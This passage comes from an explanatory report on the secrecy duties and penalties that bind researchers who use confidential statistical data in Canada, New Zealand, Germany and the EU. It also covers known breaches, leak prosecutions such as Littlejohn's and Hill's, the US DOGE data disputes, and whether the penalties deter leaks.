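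Section 34 covers information that might affect the market value of a security or of "any product or article". Anyone who has taken the employee's oath and wilfully discloses such information, or uses it to speculate, faces up to five years in prison, a fine of C$5,000, or both. Parliament probably had in mind people who leak economic figures before publication, but the wording also covers products such as cement. In the earlier example, a customer used the leaked sales figure to bargain down the price. A prosecutor would have to prove only that the figure might affect the market value of cement, so the economist could face a maximum sentence ten times the ordinary one for her remark at the seminar.

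A prosecution under section 34 might be open to a constitutional challenge. Canada's Charter of Rights gives a defendant who faces five years or more in prison the right to a jury, but section 34 provides only for summary conviction, a simpler procedure without one.

Canadian law gives firms strong protection in court. A survey return can't be used as evidence except in a prosecution under the Statistics Act, and no court can make a sworn person testify about what they saw. Outside court, the protection has some large exceptions. The Chief Statistician may order the release of a list of firms with their addresses, products and size bands, so anyone might learn that a company makes cement and roughly how many people it employs, but not how much it sells. The Chief Statistician may also release any information about a railway, airline, pipeline or power company without its consent.

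### Canadian data without the oath

Section 17 restricts who may examine returns and identifying information. A researcher who examines neither doesn't need to become a deemed employee, and Statistics Canada can offer her other kinds of access.

Statistics Canada offers two kinds of access that don't require a contract, a security check or an oath. Real Time Remote Access lets a researcher send a program to the agency's computers and get back tables without seeing any record. Public-use files are samples from which staff have removed or blurred anything that might identify someone. Both are much less useful for a study of cement producers, because the economist couldn't look into an odd value, and any table precise enough to show three producers would fail the agency's checks. A researcher who needs individual firms' records still has to take the oath.

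### New Zealand: a certificate, and fines

New Zealand doesn't treat researchers as staff. The New Zealand Parliament's *Data and Statistics Act 2022* (2022), which replaced a statute from 1975, has a separate part on access for research. The Government Statistician, who runs the statistics office Stats NZ, may authorise access if satisfied that:

- the research is in the public interest;
- the applicant is an appropriate researcher;
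- suitable measures protect the data;
- each person who will see the data has completed a certificate of confidentiality.

An applicant outside New Zealand has to go through one more check, on how well foreign law and other safeguards would protect the data.

New Zealand's public-interest test is broader than Britain's. The Statistician must consider how the research might contribute to the well-being of Māori, the country's indigenous people, and whether it might harm them or any other individual or organisation. A study that showed the largest cement maker overcharging could harm that firm, so the Statistician would have to consider that harm, though the Act doesn't specify how much weight to give it. An appropriate researcher needs the skill to analyse the data and to use them in an ethically and culturally appropriate way.

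Stats NZ's employees must also complete a certificate, but completing one doesn't make a researcher an employee. A researcher's obligations don't end when the project does. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Stats NZ's most valuable source of official data to get $58m makeover* (2026), a story by the public broadcaster RNZ, users of Stats NZ's main research database have complained that they must sign a lifelong agreement and can use the data in few places. The complaint about the agreement is a little surprising, since American researchers also swear to secrecy for life.

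The Act makes each of the following an offence:

- knowingly breaking an obligation in the certificate, or knowingly lying about whether one has broken it;
- knowingly using the data for anything except the authorised research, which covers browsing;
- knowingly publishing data while aware that reasonable steps to hide identities are missing, or reckless about it;
- disclosing the data to someone while knowing that the person has no authorisation, or being reckless about it;
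- knowingly obtaining data from a researcher, and keeping or using them, while knowing that she knew or was reckless about the recipient's lack of authorisation.

The last offence could apply to the trade journalist who printed the sales figure. The prosecutor would have to prove what the journalist knew about the economist's state of mind, which is difficult if the journalist only heard a number at a seminar.

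The maximum penalty for each offence is a fine of NZ$5,000 for an individual or NZ$15,000 for an organisation, with no prison term. Prosecutors must file the charge within 12 months of the offence, even if nobody discovers the leak until later.

The hidden column is a harder case. The economist didn't know she was publishing a firm's sales, so she probably didn't commit the publishing offence. But the offence of disclosing data to an unauthorised person requires only that she was reckless about whether the recipient was authorised, and she knew her colleague wasn't. A court would probably still want proof that she knew she was sending data from the file.

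### A notice that needs no court

The Act also lets the Statistician stop a researcher without a prosecution. The Statistician can issue a compliance notice ordering someone to stop or to put things right if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person is breaking the rules on research access, or is likely to. The researcher has 20 working days to ask for a review by someone who had no part in the notice. The notice stays in force during the review, and ignoring it without a reasonable excuse is an offence with the same maximum fines.

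Before the Act passed, Stats NZ considered keeping only criminal sanctions, with penalties in line with comparable offences in other laws. The combination Parliament passed seems better suited to carelessness, because a compliance notice could require the economist to ask her colleague to delete the spreadsheet without anyone having to prove her intent.

If the Statistician agrees, a ministry's chief executive may admit researchers to the ministry's own data under the same tests and duties, and may issue compliance notices. But the offences of misusing and passing on data apply to a person "authorised under section 48", and a ministry's researcher gets her authority through section 56, which applies section 48 to the ministry. A court would probably accept that this counts as authorisation under section 48, but a defendant could dispute it, so the offence of breaking the certificate would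 be a safer charge.

### What New Zealand is changing

The cement economist would use Stats NZ's Longitudinal Business Database. Tax data link it to the Integrated Data Infrastructure (IDI), which combines records on people's education, income, health and dealings with the justice system. According to the University of Auckland's *Accessing the Stats NZ Database*, researchers based in New Zealand can apply for IDI records but may use them only in a secure data lab.

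The government's 2026 budget gave NZ$58 million over four years to rebuild the IDI. The project should let Stats NZ load new data and serve researchers faster, and let more of them work at once. It may ease the complaint about slow and awkward access, but it doesn't change the certificate.

In August 2026 the government also began an Admin Data Improvement Plan. Administrative data are the records that agencies collect in their ordinary work, for instance when someone applies for a licence or a benefit. The statistics minister, Scott Simpson, announced the plan in the New Zealand National Party's *Cross-government plan to deliver stronger data* (2026) and said it aimed to make those records more useful for decisions on education, health services, housing and infrastructure. Better records should help researchers too, but the plan can't by itself change who may see the data or the penalties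 for a breach, because Parliament set those rules in the 2022 Act.

### Germany: an official's duty for people who are not officials

Germany admits researchers under section 16(6) of its 1987 Federal Statistics Act. The text in the *Gesetz über die Statistik für Bundeszwecke* (1987), from the Bundesministerium der Justiz (justice ministry), includes amendments up to December 2022. According to the *Auszug aus dem Bundesstatistikgesetz*, an extract published by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, the federal and state statistical offices may send individual records to universities and other independent research institutions only if tracing a record to its source would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. German statisticians call such records de facto anonymous.

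Few files about cement makers would pass that test, so an economist studying the industry would need the route added to the Act in 2016. It lets researchers work on the offices' own secure premises with records stripped only of direct identifiers, such as names and addresses.

Everyone who gets access must already have an official's duty of secrecy or take one on. Most professors at German state universities are civil servants, so they have the duty through their jobs. A visiting French economist usually doesn't, so section 16(7) requires that she be formally bound to secrecy before the office gives her any data.

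A 1974 statute sets out the German procedure. An official meets the researcher in person, explains her duty of confidentiality and warns her that breaking it is a crime. She signs a record of the conversation and receives a copy. The signed record gives the office written proof that she knew the rules. She doesn't swear an oath, and the statute doesn't require a background investigation.

From then on, Germany's Criminal Code applies its secrecy offences to her as it does to people in public service:

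- Section 203 punishes the disclosure of another person's secret, including a business secret, with up to a year in prison or a fine. The maximum rises to two years if she did it for payment, to enrich someone or to harm someone.
- Section 204 punishes exploiting such a secret, for instance by trading on it, with up to two years or a fine.
- Section 353b punishes disclosures that endanger important public interests with up to five years or a fine.

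Section 353b would be difficult to use against the economist because one firm's cement sales are hardly an important public interest, though a prosecutor could argue that the leak endangered public trust in official statistics. The more natural charge is section 203, which normally requires a complaint from the victim, so the cement firm could decide whether the case went ahead. The firm might keep quiet to avoid drawing attention to its 80% share of the market, which would leave the statistical office with only its own administrative sanctions.

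All these offences require intent to disclose, because German criminal law punishes negligence only where a statute expressly says so. Disclosing data through a forgotten spreadsheet column would therefore not be a crime.

### The ban on re-identification

Germany separately punishes attempts to find out whose record is whose. Section 21 of the Federal Statistics Act forbids anyone to combine individual records from federal statistics with each other, or with other information, in order to link them to a person, company or workplace. Section 22 makes this a crime punishable by up to a year in prison or a fine. The rule applies even to people who have never taken on a formal obligation, and even if they don't tell anyone what they found.

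If the economist compares a file of anonymous factories with the output figures in a cement company's annual report and finds the matching record, she has probably already committed the German offence, even if she deletes her notes afterwards. Britain's re-identification offence would not cover a company's record. The German ban applies less clearly if she simply recognises the largest producer from its size, because it prohibits combining data for the purpose of identification, and she may have combined nothing.

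A ban like this can be useful because prosecutors don't have to trace a leak back to its source. But it is very hard to detect a researcher matching two files on her own computer. She can't bring a second file onto the office's premises, so the ban probably matters most for the files that offices send out.

Germany's *Referentenentwurf* (ministerial draft) for a Research Data Act aims to improve and simplify data access and linking for both public and private research. The coalition parties promised such a law early in the current parliament. Including private research would be a notable extension, since section 16(6) admits only institutions that do independent research. The draft could change considerably before parliament votes on it.

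### The EU approves the institution before the researcher

National statistical offices send individual survey records to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Regulation 223/2009, the EU's basic law on statistics, lets Eurostat give researchers access to records that allow only indirect identification, meaning they carry no names or addresses. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 557/2013* (2013) sets out the procedure. It also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein as part of the agreement that extends EU market rules to those countries, according to EFTA's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 557/2013*.

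Article 3 of the European Commission's regulation sets five conditions for access. A recognised research entity must request access, submit a suitable proposal and indicate the type of data it wants. Eurostat or a facility it has accredited must provide the access, and the national authority that supplied the data must approve it.

Before Eurostat accepts an institution as a recognised research entity, it considers whether research is among the institution's stated purposes, whether the institution has a record of publishing good work, whether its researchers can reach their conclusions independently, and whether it can keep data secure. A research department inside a larger body can qualify if it is separate from the body's policy work. An official of the institution then signs an undertaking that covers all of its researchers who will use the data and sets out the sanctions for a breach.

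Under the regulation that the 2013 one replaced, universities established under EU or member-state law qualified directly, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 29 April 2004* (2004). Other agencies and institutions needed an opinion from a committee on statistical confidentiality. The current criteria now apply to every applicant.

Once Eurostat has recognised her university, the economist can propose a project. The proposal must name everyone who will see the data and explain why public data isn't enough. Each named researcher also signs a confidentiality declaration, so the economist has a duty of confidentiality whether or not she counts as one of the university's people, whereas in Australia her duty depends on that.

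The data come in two forms. Statisticians alter or coarsen details in scientific-use files to lower the risk of identification, and a researcher may be able to use these files at her own institution. Secure-use files have only direct identifiers removed, so she must use them through a secure facility, where staff check her results before release.

National approvals can limit what a researcher can study. Suppose she wants to use the Community Innovation Survey, which asks firms across Europe about innovation, to find out whether cement makers with few rivals spend less on new processes. Each country can refuse to let her use its firms' data. If a country with three cement makers refuses and one with thirty agrees, her sample will lack the concentrated markets she wanted to study.

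### Why member states have to punish a breach

Eurostat can refuse a researcher further data and stop dealing with her institution, but it can't prosecute her. The EU's treaties let it require member states to criminalise certain conduct, mainly through directives that set minimum rules, though national parliaments write the offences and national courts try them. The European Public Prosecutor's Office handles only crimes against the EU's financial interests. So Regulation 223/2009 requires member states and the Commission to take appropriate measures to prevent and sanction breaches of statistical confidentiality, without setting a prison term.

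Two researchers can therefore sign the same declaration and face different penalties. For example, a professor and a doctoral student on a scholarship might both use a Eurostat file at a university in Munich. The professor is a civil servant, so the Criminal Code's secrecy offences already apply to what she learns in that role. The student is probably not an official, and signing Eurostat's declaration is not the same as taking on a formal obligation under German law. If the student leaked a firm's figures, a German prosecutor might find that no offence applied, unless the student had also tried to identify the firm. The university could still discipline the student, and Eurostat could cut off both researchers' access.

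### Researchers beyond the reach of the courts

Secrecy laws are hardest to enforce when the researcher is in another country, for example if the cement economist finished her project in Wellington, moved to Sydney and revealed the sales figure there.

New Zealand may be unable to prosecute a breach committed wholly abroad, because its general criminal law does not treat such an act as a crime unless a statute provides otherwise, and the offences in the 2022 Act do not extend overseas. Canada has a similar general rule. German law reaches further, at least for firms, because the Criminal Code covers breaches of the business secrets of companies based in Germany even if the breach happens abroad.

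Even if a country's law covers a researcher abroad, the country still has to bring her to court. Extradition treaties commonly require an offence that carries at least a year in prison. New Zealand's offences, which carry fines, would not qualify. Neither would Canada's ordinary offence, which carries six months, though its offence for market-sensitive leaks carries five years and might. Within the EU, a country can issue a European arrest warrant for an offence with a maximum sentence of at least twelve months, which section 203 of the German Criminal Code just meets. The country where the researcher lives may still check whether her conduct is a crime there too. Few prosecutors would go through this process over a leak of one firm's sales figures.

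A maximum sentence can therefore matter even if no judge would ever impose it, because it helps determine whether extradition is possible. This is a reasonable argument for maximums above one year, but a weak one for a maximum of five years.

Most data custodians prefer to deal with the problem before they grant access. The US Census Bureau requires its sworn researchers to live in the United States. The Australian Bureau of Statistics assesses each request for remote use from abroad. According to its *Access outside of Australia* (2025), even an Australian researcher who is temporarily overseas needs final approval from the head of the bureau.

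New Zealand's Act has the most explicit test for overseas applicants of the laws covered here. The Statistician must consider whether the applicant is under a duty to protect the data that is comparable overall to the Act's own safeguards. The factors are the laws where the applicant is, the applicant's relationship with Stats NZ, and any means of making the applicant comply, which can include a contract. "Overseas" depends on where the applicant is, not on citizenship, so a New Zealander in Paris counts as overseas. That makes more sense than a nationality test, since a court's practical power depends mostly on where the person is. But the test applies when a researcher asks for access, and the Act has no equivalent check for someone who gets access in Wellington and later emigrates.

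The EU's system relies on the institution instead. If the economist moves to Brazil after leaking a file, her old university in Paris has signed an undertaking and still wants data for its other researchers. This gives Eurostat some leverage that doesn't depend on extradition, although colleagues who had nothing to do with the leak may suffer the consequences.

| | Who is bound | By what act | Maximum penalty | Foreign researchers |
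| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Deemed employees, including people under contract to Statistics Canada | Oath or affirmation | C$1,000, six months in prison, or both; C$5,000, five years, or both for market-sensitive information | No nationality test in the Act; acts committed abroad are generally outside Canadian criminal law |
| New Zealand | Each person who sees the data for research | Certificate of confidentiality | Fine of NZ$5,000 for an individual, NZ$15,000 for an organisation | People outside the country face an extra test of comparable safeguards |
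| Germany | Officials, and outsiders who take on an official's duty; the ban on re-identification binds everyone | Formal obligation, with a spoken warning and a signed record | Usually one year in prison or a fine; two years for gain or harm; five if important public interests are endangered | No nationality test in the research gateway; the offences can reach leaks abroad of German firms' business secrets |
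| European Union | The recognised research entity and each named researcher | Institutional undertaking and individual declaration | Set by national law; Eurostat can end access | Recognition depends on the institution; punishment depends on the law of a country that can reach the researcher |

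## Has any researcher been punished for breaking confidentiality?

There appears to be no publicly known prosecution of an outside researcher under the laws described so far. The known punishments are administrative, mostly suspensions of access. The people imprisoned for government leaks were insiders.

The evidence that no researchers have been prosecuted is thin, because prosecutors don't publish lists of cases by type of defendant and officials rarely state that there have been none. Most countries have published nothing either way.

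| Law | Known prosecution of an outside researcher | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US census law (Title 13) | None | Silence |
| CIPSEA, the law US statistical agencies share | None | Silence |
| UK Acts of 2007 and 2017 | None | Silence; ministers have answered only about earlier censuses |
| Australia's data-sharing Act of 2022 | None | No university had received data by November 2025, so no academic could have leaked any |
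| Australia's Census and Statistics Act 1905 | None | Silence |
| Canada's Statistics Act | None | Silence |
| New Zealand's Act of 2022 | None | Reports of breaches, mostly small mistakes |
| German and other European laws | None | Silence |

The U.S. Census Bureau's public page *Federal Law* says that anyone who breaks census secrecy "will face severe penalties". The Congressional Research Service describes those penalties but gives no record of their use. One annotated copy of the U.S. Code lists two authorities related to section 214, the census secrecy offence: a 1958 ruling on evidence in an antitrust case and a 2010 legal opinion for the government. Neither is a prosecution for a leak. But a case that ended in a guilty plea might never produce a published ruling, so an annotated code could easily omit it.

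According to Hansard (1991), the record of Parliament, a British health minister told an MP in December 1991 that no one had been prosecuted for disclosing information from that year's census. He added that the authorities had prosecuted one enumerator, a field worker who collects census forms, after the 1971 census. His statement about the 1991 census covered only the eight months since it was taken, and his answer predates both Acts that now govern researchers.

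Six years later another MP asked how many people the authorities had prosecuted in 1996 for releasing information without permission. The Home Office minister replied that there had been no cases under the Official Secrets Act in 1995, and that nobody held central figures on the "numerous other statutory provisions" (Hansard, 1997). The offences that cover researchers are in provisions of that kind. The UK Statistics Authority's public register doesn't help much either, because it lists people who are accredited. Someone who lost accreditation for misconduct would presumably drop off the list just as a retired researcher would.

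In Germany, conviction totals would not show whether any researcher has been punished, because Section 203 of the Criminal Code, the most natural charge against a researcher, also covers doctors and lawyers who reveal their clients' secrets.

### What researchers do wrong, and who notices

The best-known count of breaches comes from New Zealand. According to *New Zealand government database breached over a hundred times*, a summary by the privacy association IAPP of a story on the news site Stuff, users broke the rules of the Integrated Data Infrastructure, the country's linked research database, more than a hundred times after 2015. Most were researchers' rounding errors, and Stats NZ said that no citizen's privacy had been harmed.

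A mistake in rounding can be a breach because exact counts can expose people when someone subtracts one table from another. If one table shows 7 low-paid cement workers in a town and a second table that leaves out one plant shows 6, that plant has exactly one low-paid worker. Stats NZ therefore has researchers randomly round counts to a multiple of three, so a count of 7 becomes 6 or 9. A researcher who forgets to round one cell has broken the rules, though usually nobody could learn anything about an individual from it.

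Stats NZ can find such mistakes when it checks results before release. It also seems to audit the labs, since Ryan asked for copies of an annual "Data Lab audit" in *IDI Security policies and audits*, a request under New Zealand's freedom of information law. Both methods catch errors only in what researchers write down, so they would miss the cement economist repeating a sales figure from memory.

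Denmark publishes an unusually detailed scale of punishments. Under Statistics Denmark's *Sanction rules*, breaches include taking a screenshot, copying down figures by hand and exporting a file that contains individual records. As soon as the office learns of a breach, it suspends the user and closes the project to everyone working on it until the user's institution explains what happened and produces a plan to prevent a repeat. The office requires evidence, such as minutes of meetings, rather than statements of intent, and then takes about eight working days to decide.

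| Suspension under the Danish research scheme | First breach | Second within two years | Third within two years | Fourth within two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less severe (thoughtless or accidental) | Until the office can approve the report | 1 month | 3 months | Decided case by case; the institution may lose its authorisation |
| Severe (deliberate) | 3 months | 3 months; the institution or user may lose access altogether | 6 months | Decided case by case; the institution may lose its authorisation |

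The office counts earlier breaches by institution, so a doctoral student's careless breach can increase the penalty for a colleague who commits a later one. After repeated breaches, it can shut out everyone at the institution. *Hjemsendelse af analyseresultater*, a Danish guide to exporting results, justifies this by saying that a serious breach suggests the institution hasn't taken its responsibility seriously enough. Danish universities may reasonably question how much they can do to stop an individual researcher from photographing data with a phone.

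Researchers have to report their own breaches, which counts in their favour. If the economist exported a spreadsheet with a hidden column of firms' sales and reported it the same day, she would probably be back at work within weeks. Her case would look worse if the export software had warned her and she had ignored the warning. A single slip in rounding or a similar disclosure rule brings no sanction.

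Many breaches probably result from confusion. Statistics Denmark acknowledged in its annual report, *Årsrapport for Forskningsservice 2024* (2025), that many users get lost in the export rules. It had created a post for someone to explain them, and it introduced a new sanctions policy the same year, though we can't tell from the policy's scale of punishments how often the office uses it. The scheme had 541 authorised institutions by the end of 2025 (*Årsrapport for Forskningsservice 2025*, 2026).

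The most serious recent case involved UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on volunteers, rather than a statistical agency. UK Biobank gave de-identified records to researchers at three academic institutions, and someone then advertised the data for sale on a Chinese website owned by Alibaba. According to Becaris Publishing, UK Biobank treated this as a breach of its contracts and suspended the three institutions and the individuals responsible. The website removed the listings, and UK Biobank found no evidence that anyone had bought the data. The British government opened an investigation. UK Biobank's own controls don't seem to have exposed the leak, since the data were already on public sale, so a more discreet seller might not have been caught.

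### Two leakers who went to prison

Charles Littlejohn, who worked for a consulting firm with IRS contracts, took Donald Trump's tax returns and gave them to the *New York Times*. He later took data on thousands of other wealthy Americans and gave them to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation. He ran broad searches to hide what he was looking for, and moved the files through a private website to avoid the IRS's checks on large transfers. In October 2023 he pleaded guilty to one count of disclosing tax return information under section 7213 of the tax code. In January 2024 a judge sentenced him to the maximum of five years in prison and fined him $5,000.

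While working at the Australian Bureau of Statistics in 2013 and 2014, Christopher Hill passed unpublished figures, including employment numbers, to Lukas Kamay, a university friend who worked at a bank. Kamay bet on the Australian dollar shortly before the Bureau published the figures and made about A$7 million. In March 2015 a court in Melbourne sentenced Hill to three years and three months in prison and Kamay to seven years and three months, for offences that included insider trading and, in Hill's case, abuse of public office. Hill leaked totals, not microdata, so he didn't expose any person or firm that had answered a survey.

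The leaks by Littlejohn and Hill left evidence that most breaches by researchers wouldn't. Readers could see that ProPublica's figures came from tax files, which only a limited number of people could access. Investigators could compare the times of Kamay's trades with the Bureau's release schedule, and the profits gave Kamay and Hill an obvious motive. Both leaks were also clearly deliberate. Littlejohn had taken steps to avoid detection, which made it very hard to claim an accident.

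The cement economist's remark at a seminar would leave almost no comparable evidence. There would be no file transfer or payment, and the figure could plausibly have come from a trade magazine. If she sold the figure to a rival cement maker, her case would look much more like Hill's.

Hill's case also shows why a search for convictions under secrecy laws can miss leakers. Prosecutors can often choose between charges, and a secrecy offence may not be the easiest or the most serious. When an employee of New Zealand's health service leaked Covid vaccination data, the police charged the employee with accessing a computer system for a dishonest purpose, according to Health New Zealand. A researcher who stole microdata might also face a computer or fraud charge, and the case then wouldn't appear among prosecutions under the statistics Act. But the prosecution of an academic for stealing census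 records would probably make the news.

### When nobody signed the form

A prosecution can also become impossible before anything leaks. For New Zealand's 2023 census, Stats NZ hired Te Pou Matakana, a Māori commissioning agency, to collect forms from 10,000 households that Stats NZ had failed to reach. This worked well for the count, bringing in about 40,000 extra forms. But Stats NZ relied on what it called a high-trust model, and the usual confidentiality certificates weren't in place.

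Gray and Heron (2024), in *Inquiry into how government agencies protected personal information*, investigated allegations that someone had misused the data but did not decide whether anyone had. The missing certificates "limited options for redress", according to the Public Service Commission's *Letter to Mr Mark Sowden*, then head of Stats NZ. Stats NZ's own staff had raised serious concerns about the subcontractors' procedures, which managers had not dealt with properly. The clearest consequence was for Sowden, who decided not to seek reappointment (RNZ, 2025).

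These were census collectors, not researchers, but the legal problem would be the same for researchers, because a person who never completed a certificate cannot break an obligation under it.

### Disclosure by governments

The US government itself made the most damaging use of American census data. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau used the 1940 census to count people of Japanese ancestry on the West Coast, in some places down to the city block. The army used these counts to plan the forced removal of about 120,000 people, most of them US citizens. The counts included no names, so they were arguably ordinary statistics.

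The Bureau went further after Congress passed the Second War Powers Act in March 1942, which let the government use census records for the war despite the secrecy law. In 2007 the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer reported that in 1943 the Bureau had given the Treasury the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Bureau's director, Kenneth Prewitt, had already apologised in 2000 for the Bureau's part in the removal of Japanese Americans. Nobody was prosecuted for handing over the list, because the Act had made it legal. That exception expired in 1947.

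An oath of secrecy can't protect people from disclosures that the law permits. In a 2010 opinion listed beside section 214, the Justice Department concluded that the PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, did not override census secrecy. Congress could still override it by passing a clearer law.

### The US access disputes of 2025 and 2026

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered every federal agency to set up a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office then associated with Elon Musk. Agencies had to give DOGE full access to their unclassified records as far as the law allowed. A team member arrived at the health department the next day.

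Much of the litigation is about whether the DOGE workers were agency employees. The Privacy Act, which protects federal records about individuals, lets an agency share them with its own employees who need them for their work. Unions sued, and Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* (2026) reported on April 1 that Judge John Bates had ruled on access at the labor and health departments. He accepted that the way the departments had granted access was "inconsistent" with federal privacy laws. But he found real doubt about whether the DOGE workers were employees of those departments, and the outcome will depend on that.

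Sworn status makes outsiders Census Bureau staff, so it protects respondents only if the law limits what staff may do. Census law sets stricter limits than the Privacy Act because section 9 allows only statistical uses.

Other disputes concerned how data was shared after access had been granted. In January 2026, government lawyers told the court in a case about Social Security records that DOGE team members had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. The agency had referred two of them for possible violations of the Hatch Act, which restricts federal employees' political activity. In August 2025 the IRS gave the immigration enforcement agency the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers, and that November a federal judge found that this was probably unlawful. Secrecy offences are hard to apply to a transfer like that, because a department made it as a matter of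 policy and its officials can say they believed it was legal.

There is no public proof that anyone received Special Sworn Status at the Census Bureau to do non-statistical work, but the disputes may still have done harm. Current and former Census Bureau workers told NPR (Wang 2025) that DOGE's push for data had made it harder to persuade people to answer surveys. This is their impression, and response rates had already been falling for decades.

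### How to read an empty docket

The absence of prosecutions might mean that researchers behave well, that nobody catches those who don't, or that agencies and prosecutors prefer not to bring cases. A rough calculation suggests that the absence alone is weak evidence that nobody has leaked. Britain has accredited about 6,400 researchers. Suppose that one in a hundred deliberately leaked something, that custodians discovered one leak in ten, and that prosecutors charged one in twenty of the leakers discovered. These rates are invented, but they aren't absurd. They imply 64 leaks and about 0.3 expected prosecutions (64 × 0.1 × 0.05), with about a 73% chance of no prosecutions at all. With no leaks that chance would be 100%, so an absence of prosecutions is only about 1.4 times as likely if nobody leaked as if 64 researchers did.

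The case that researchers behave well therefore has to rest on other evidence. The New Zealand breaches were mostly small errors, as one would expect from researchers trying to follow the rules. Custodians also select researchers who could lose their careers over a breach and would gain little from a company's sales figures. In the strictest schemes, a locked-down terminal and a check on every result make it hard to leak a whole file, even deliberately.

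Undetected breaches are a bigger worry where researchers hold files on their own machines, as under the licences that the US education statistics office has issued to universities. It is also hard to rule out that a researcher has passed on a single fact from memory, and the firm affected may never learn how its customer found out. Littlejohn and the UK Biobank sellers were noticed because their data appeared in public, which would not happen with a private leak to a business rival.

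The evidence of reluctance to prosecute researchers is indirect. Agencies do take people to court over statistics when they want to. Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, promises to use its prosecution powers "forcefully and with resolve", though it appears to mean against people who don't answer its surveys. A leak by a researcher is different, because every respondent would learn from a trial that the office had lost control of their data. The office can instead suspend the researcher the same day without publicity. The reluctance may therefore begin with the office, before a case reaches a prosecutor. There seems to be no public record of a prosecutor refusing a case that a statistical agency had referred against an outside researcher.

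Good behaviour in controlled settings probably explains most of the record, along with some undetected leaks of remembered facts and loosely held files. We could be much more confident of this if agencies published their breaches. In March, Beagle (2018), in *Breaches of IDI policy*, asked Stats NZ on behalf of the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties for a list of every breach of the rules on its research database, including the date, the rule, how long the breach went unnoticed, and whether the agency had revoked access, disciplined anyone or prosecuted. Stats NZ sent him a table in response to this ordinary information request. Any agency could publish the same columns every year without naming researchers.

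## Do the penalties deter researchers?

The penalties probably deter some deliberate leaks, but long prison terms probably add little deterrence. Criminologists have found that people respond much more to the risk of being caught than to the length of the sentence. Most of their evidence concerns ordinary crime, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to university economists.

### Detection matters more than the sentence

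Deterrence theory goes back to Cesare Beccaria, who argued in the eighteenth century that a certain but moderate punishment impresses people more than a harsh one they may escape. Nagin, an American professor of public policy, agrees but narrows the point in his research review *Deterrence*. The chance of punishment is the product of the probabilities that someone detects the offender, a prosecutor brings charges, a court convicts, and the judge imposes the sentence. Almost all the evidence that certainty deters is about detection.

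Several studies in Nagin's review looked at much heavier sentences and found small effects or none:

- Helland and Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. They compared people who had two strikes with similar people who had stood trial for a second strike but escaped with a lesser conviction. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among those with two strikes, a moderate effect for such a large threat.
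- Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending in Florida at age 18, when young people move to the harsher adult courts. The drop was tiny, and they could not distinguish it from zero.
- Hjalmarsson found that young men did notice the change at that age. Their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed less crime.

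More policing has clearer effects. Sherman and Weisburd ran a randomised experiment in which police roughly doubled patrols at some high-crime spots, and total calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

Severity still matters up to a point. In another randomised experiment, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that the imminent threat of a short jail term made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. Nagin concludes that the first increments of punishment deter, but that adding years to an already long sentence has little further deterrent effect, possibly none.

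Other reviews agree. Durlauf and Nagin report overwhelming evidence that deterrence works in many settings, but little evidence that more severe punishment has strong effects. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary, calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment, but it draws on Nagin's work, so it isn't independent confirmation.

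### How far this applies to professionals

Researchers have more to lose from detection than most offenders do. Nagin notes that the informal consequences, such as the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of social and economic standing, may far exceed the legal punishment. They can also begin with an arrest, whatever the court does later. If the Census Bureau writes to the cement economist's dean, her reputation suffers even without a prosecution. So the finding that detection matters most is probably even truer of her than of a car thief.

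The findings on policing are harder to apply to researchers. In September 1944 German soldiers arrested the Danish police force. Robbery rose sharply, but fraud, which visible policing does less to deter, was less affected. A researcher's leak is more like fraud, because she has a legitimate reason to look at the data and nobody sees the offence.

Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by acting as sentinels, whose presence stops a crime before it happens, and less by catching offenders afterwards. In a research data center, the staff who check each result before release act as sentinels.

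Deterrence also assumes that people choose to break the rule. A researcher who shares a file after forgetting that it has a hidden column of confidential data hasn't weighed the penalty against the benefit. The penalty might still make her check the file twice, but she would have to think of it at the right moment.

### Five years in prison, or one year without data

Suppose the economist is tempted to pass on a firm's sales figure. If she does, she has, to use invented probabilities, a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to prison for five years and a 1 in 10 chance of losing access to the data for a year. Multiplying each length by its probability gives an expected penalty of about 1.8 days in prison and 36.5 days without access.

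| Sanction | Chance | Length | Expected days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prison | 1 in 1,000 | 5 years | 1.8 |
| Loss of access | 1 in 10 | 1 year | 36.5 |
| Prison, with the sentence doubled | 1 in 1,000 | 10 years | 3.7 |
| Loss of access, with the chance doubled | 1 in 5 | 1 year | 73 |

A researcher's expected time without access is 20 times the expected time in prison. Doubling the prison sentence adds about two days to the expected penalty, while doubling the chance of suspension adds more than a month.

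But a day in prison is much worse than a day without data. If the economist dreads it 20 times as much, which is not absurd, the two threats are equal. A conviction would also probably end her academic career. If she has 30 working years left, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing them adds an expected loss of about 11 days, six times that from the prison term. Most of that loss would be the same with a one-year sentence.

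The sum also leaves out how she sees the risk. She may not know the real chances, and people don't reliably weigh small probabilities in proportion. She might treat 1 in 1,000 as zero, or she might worry about it a great deal. The National Institute of Justice concludes that even draconian punishment is ineffective when offenders see only a slim chance of being caught, which suggests that many people treat a slim chance as zero.

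Finally, the calculation leaves out what she would gain by disclosing the figure. The 38 expected days may not deter her if a rival cement maker offers her $200,000 for it, though almost any penalty would be enough if she only wanted to make a seminar more interesting.

### What researchers do with confidential data

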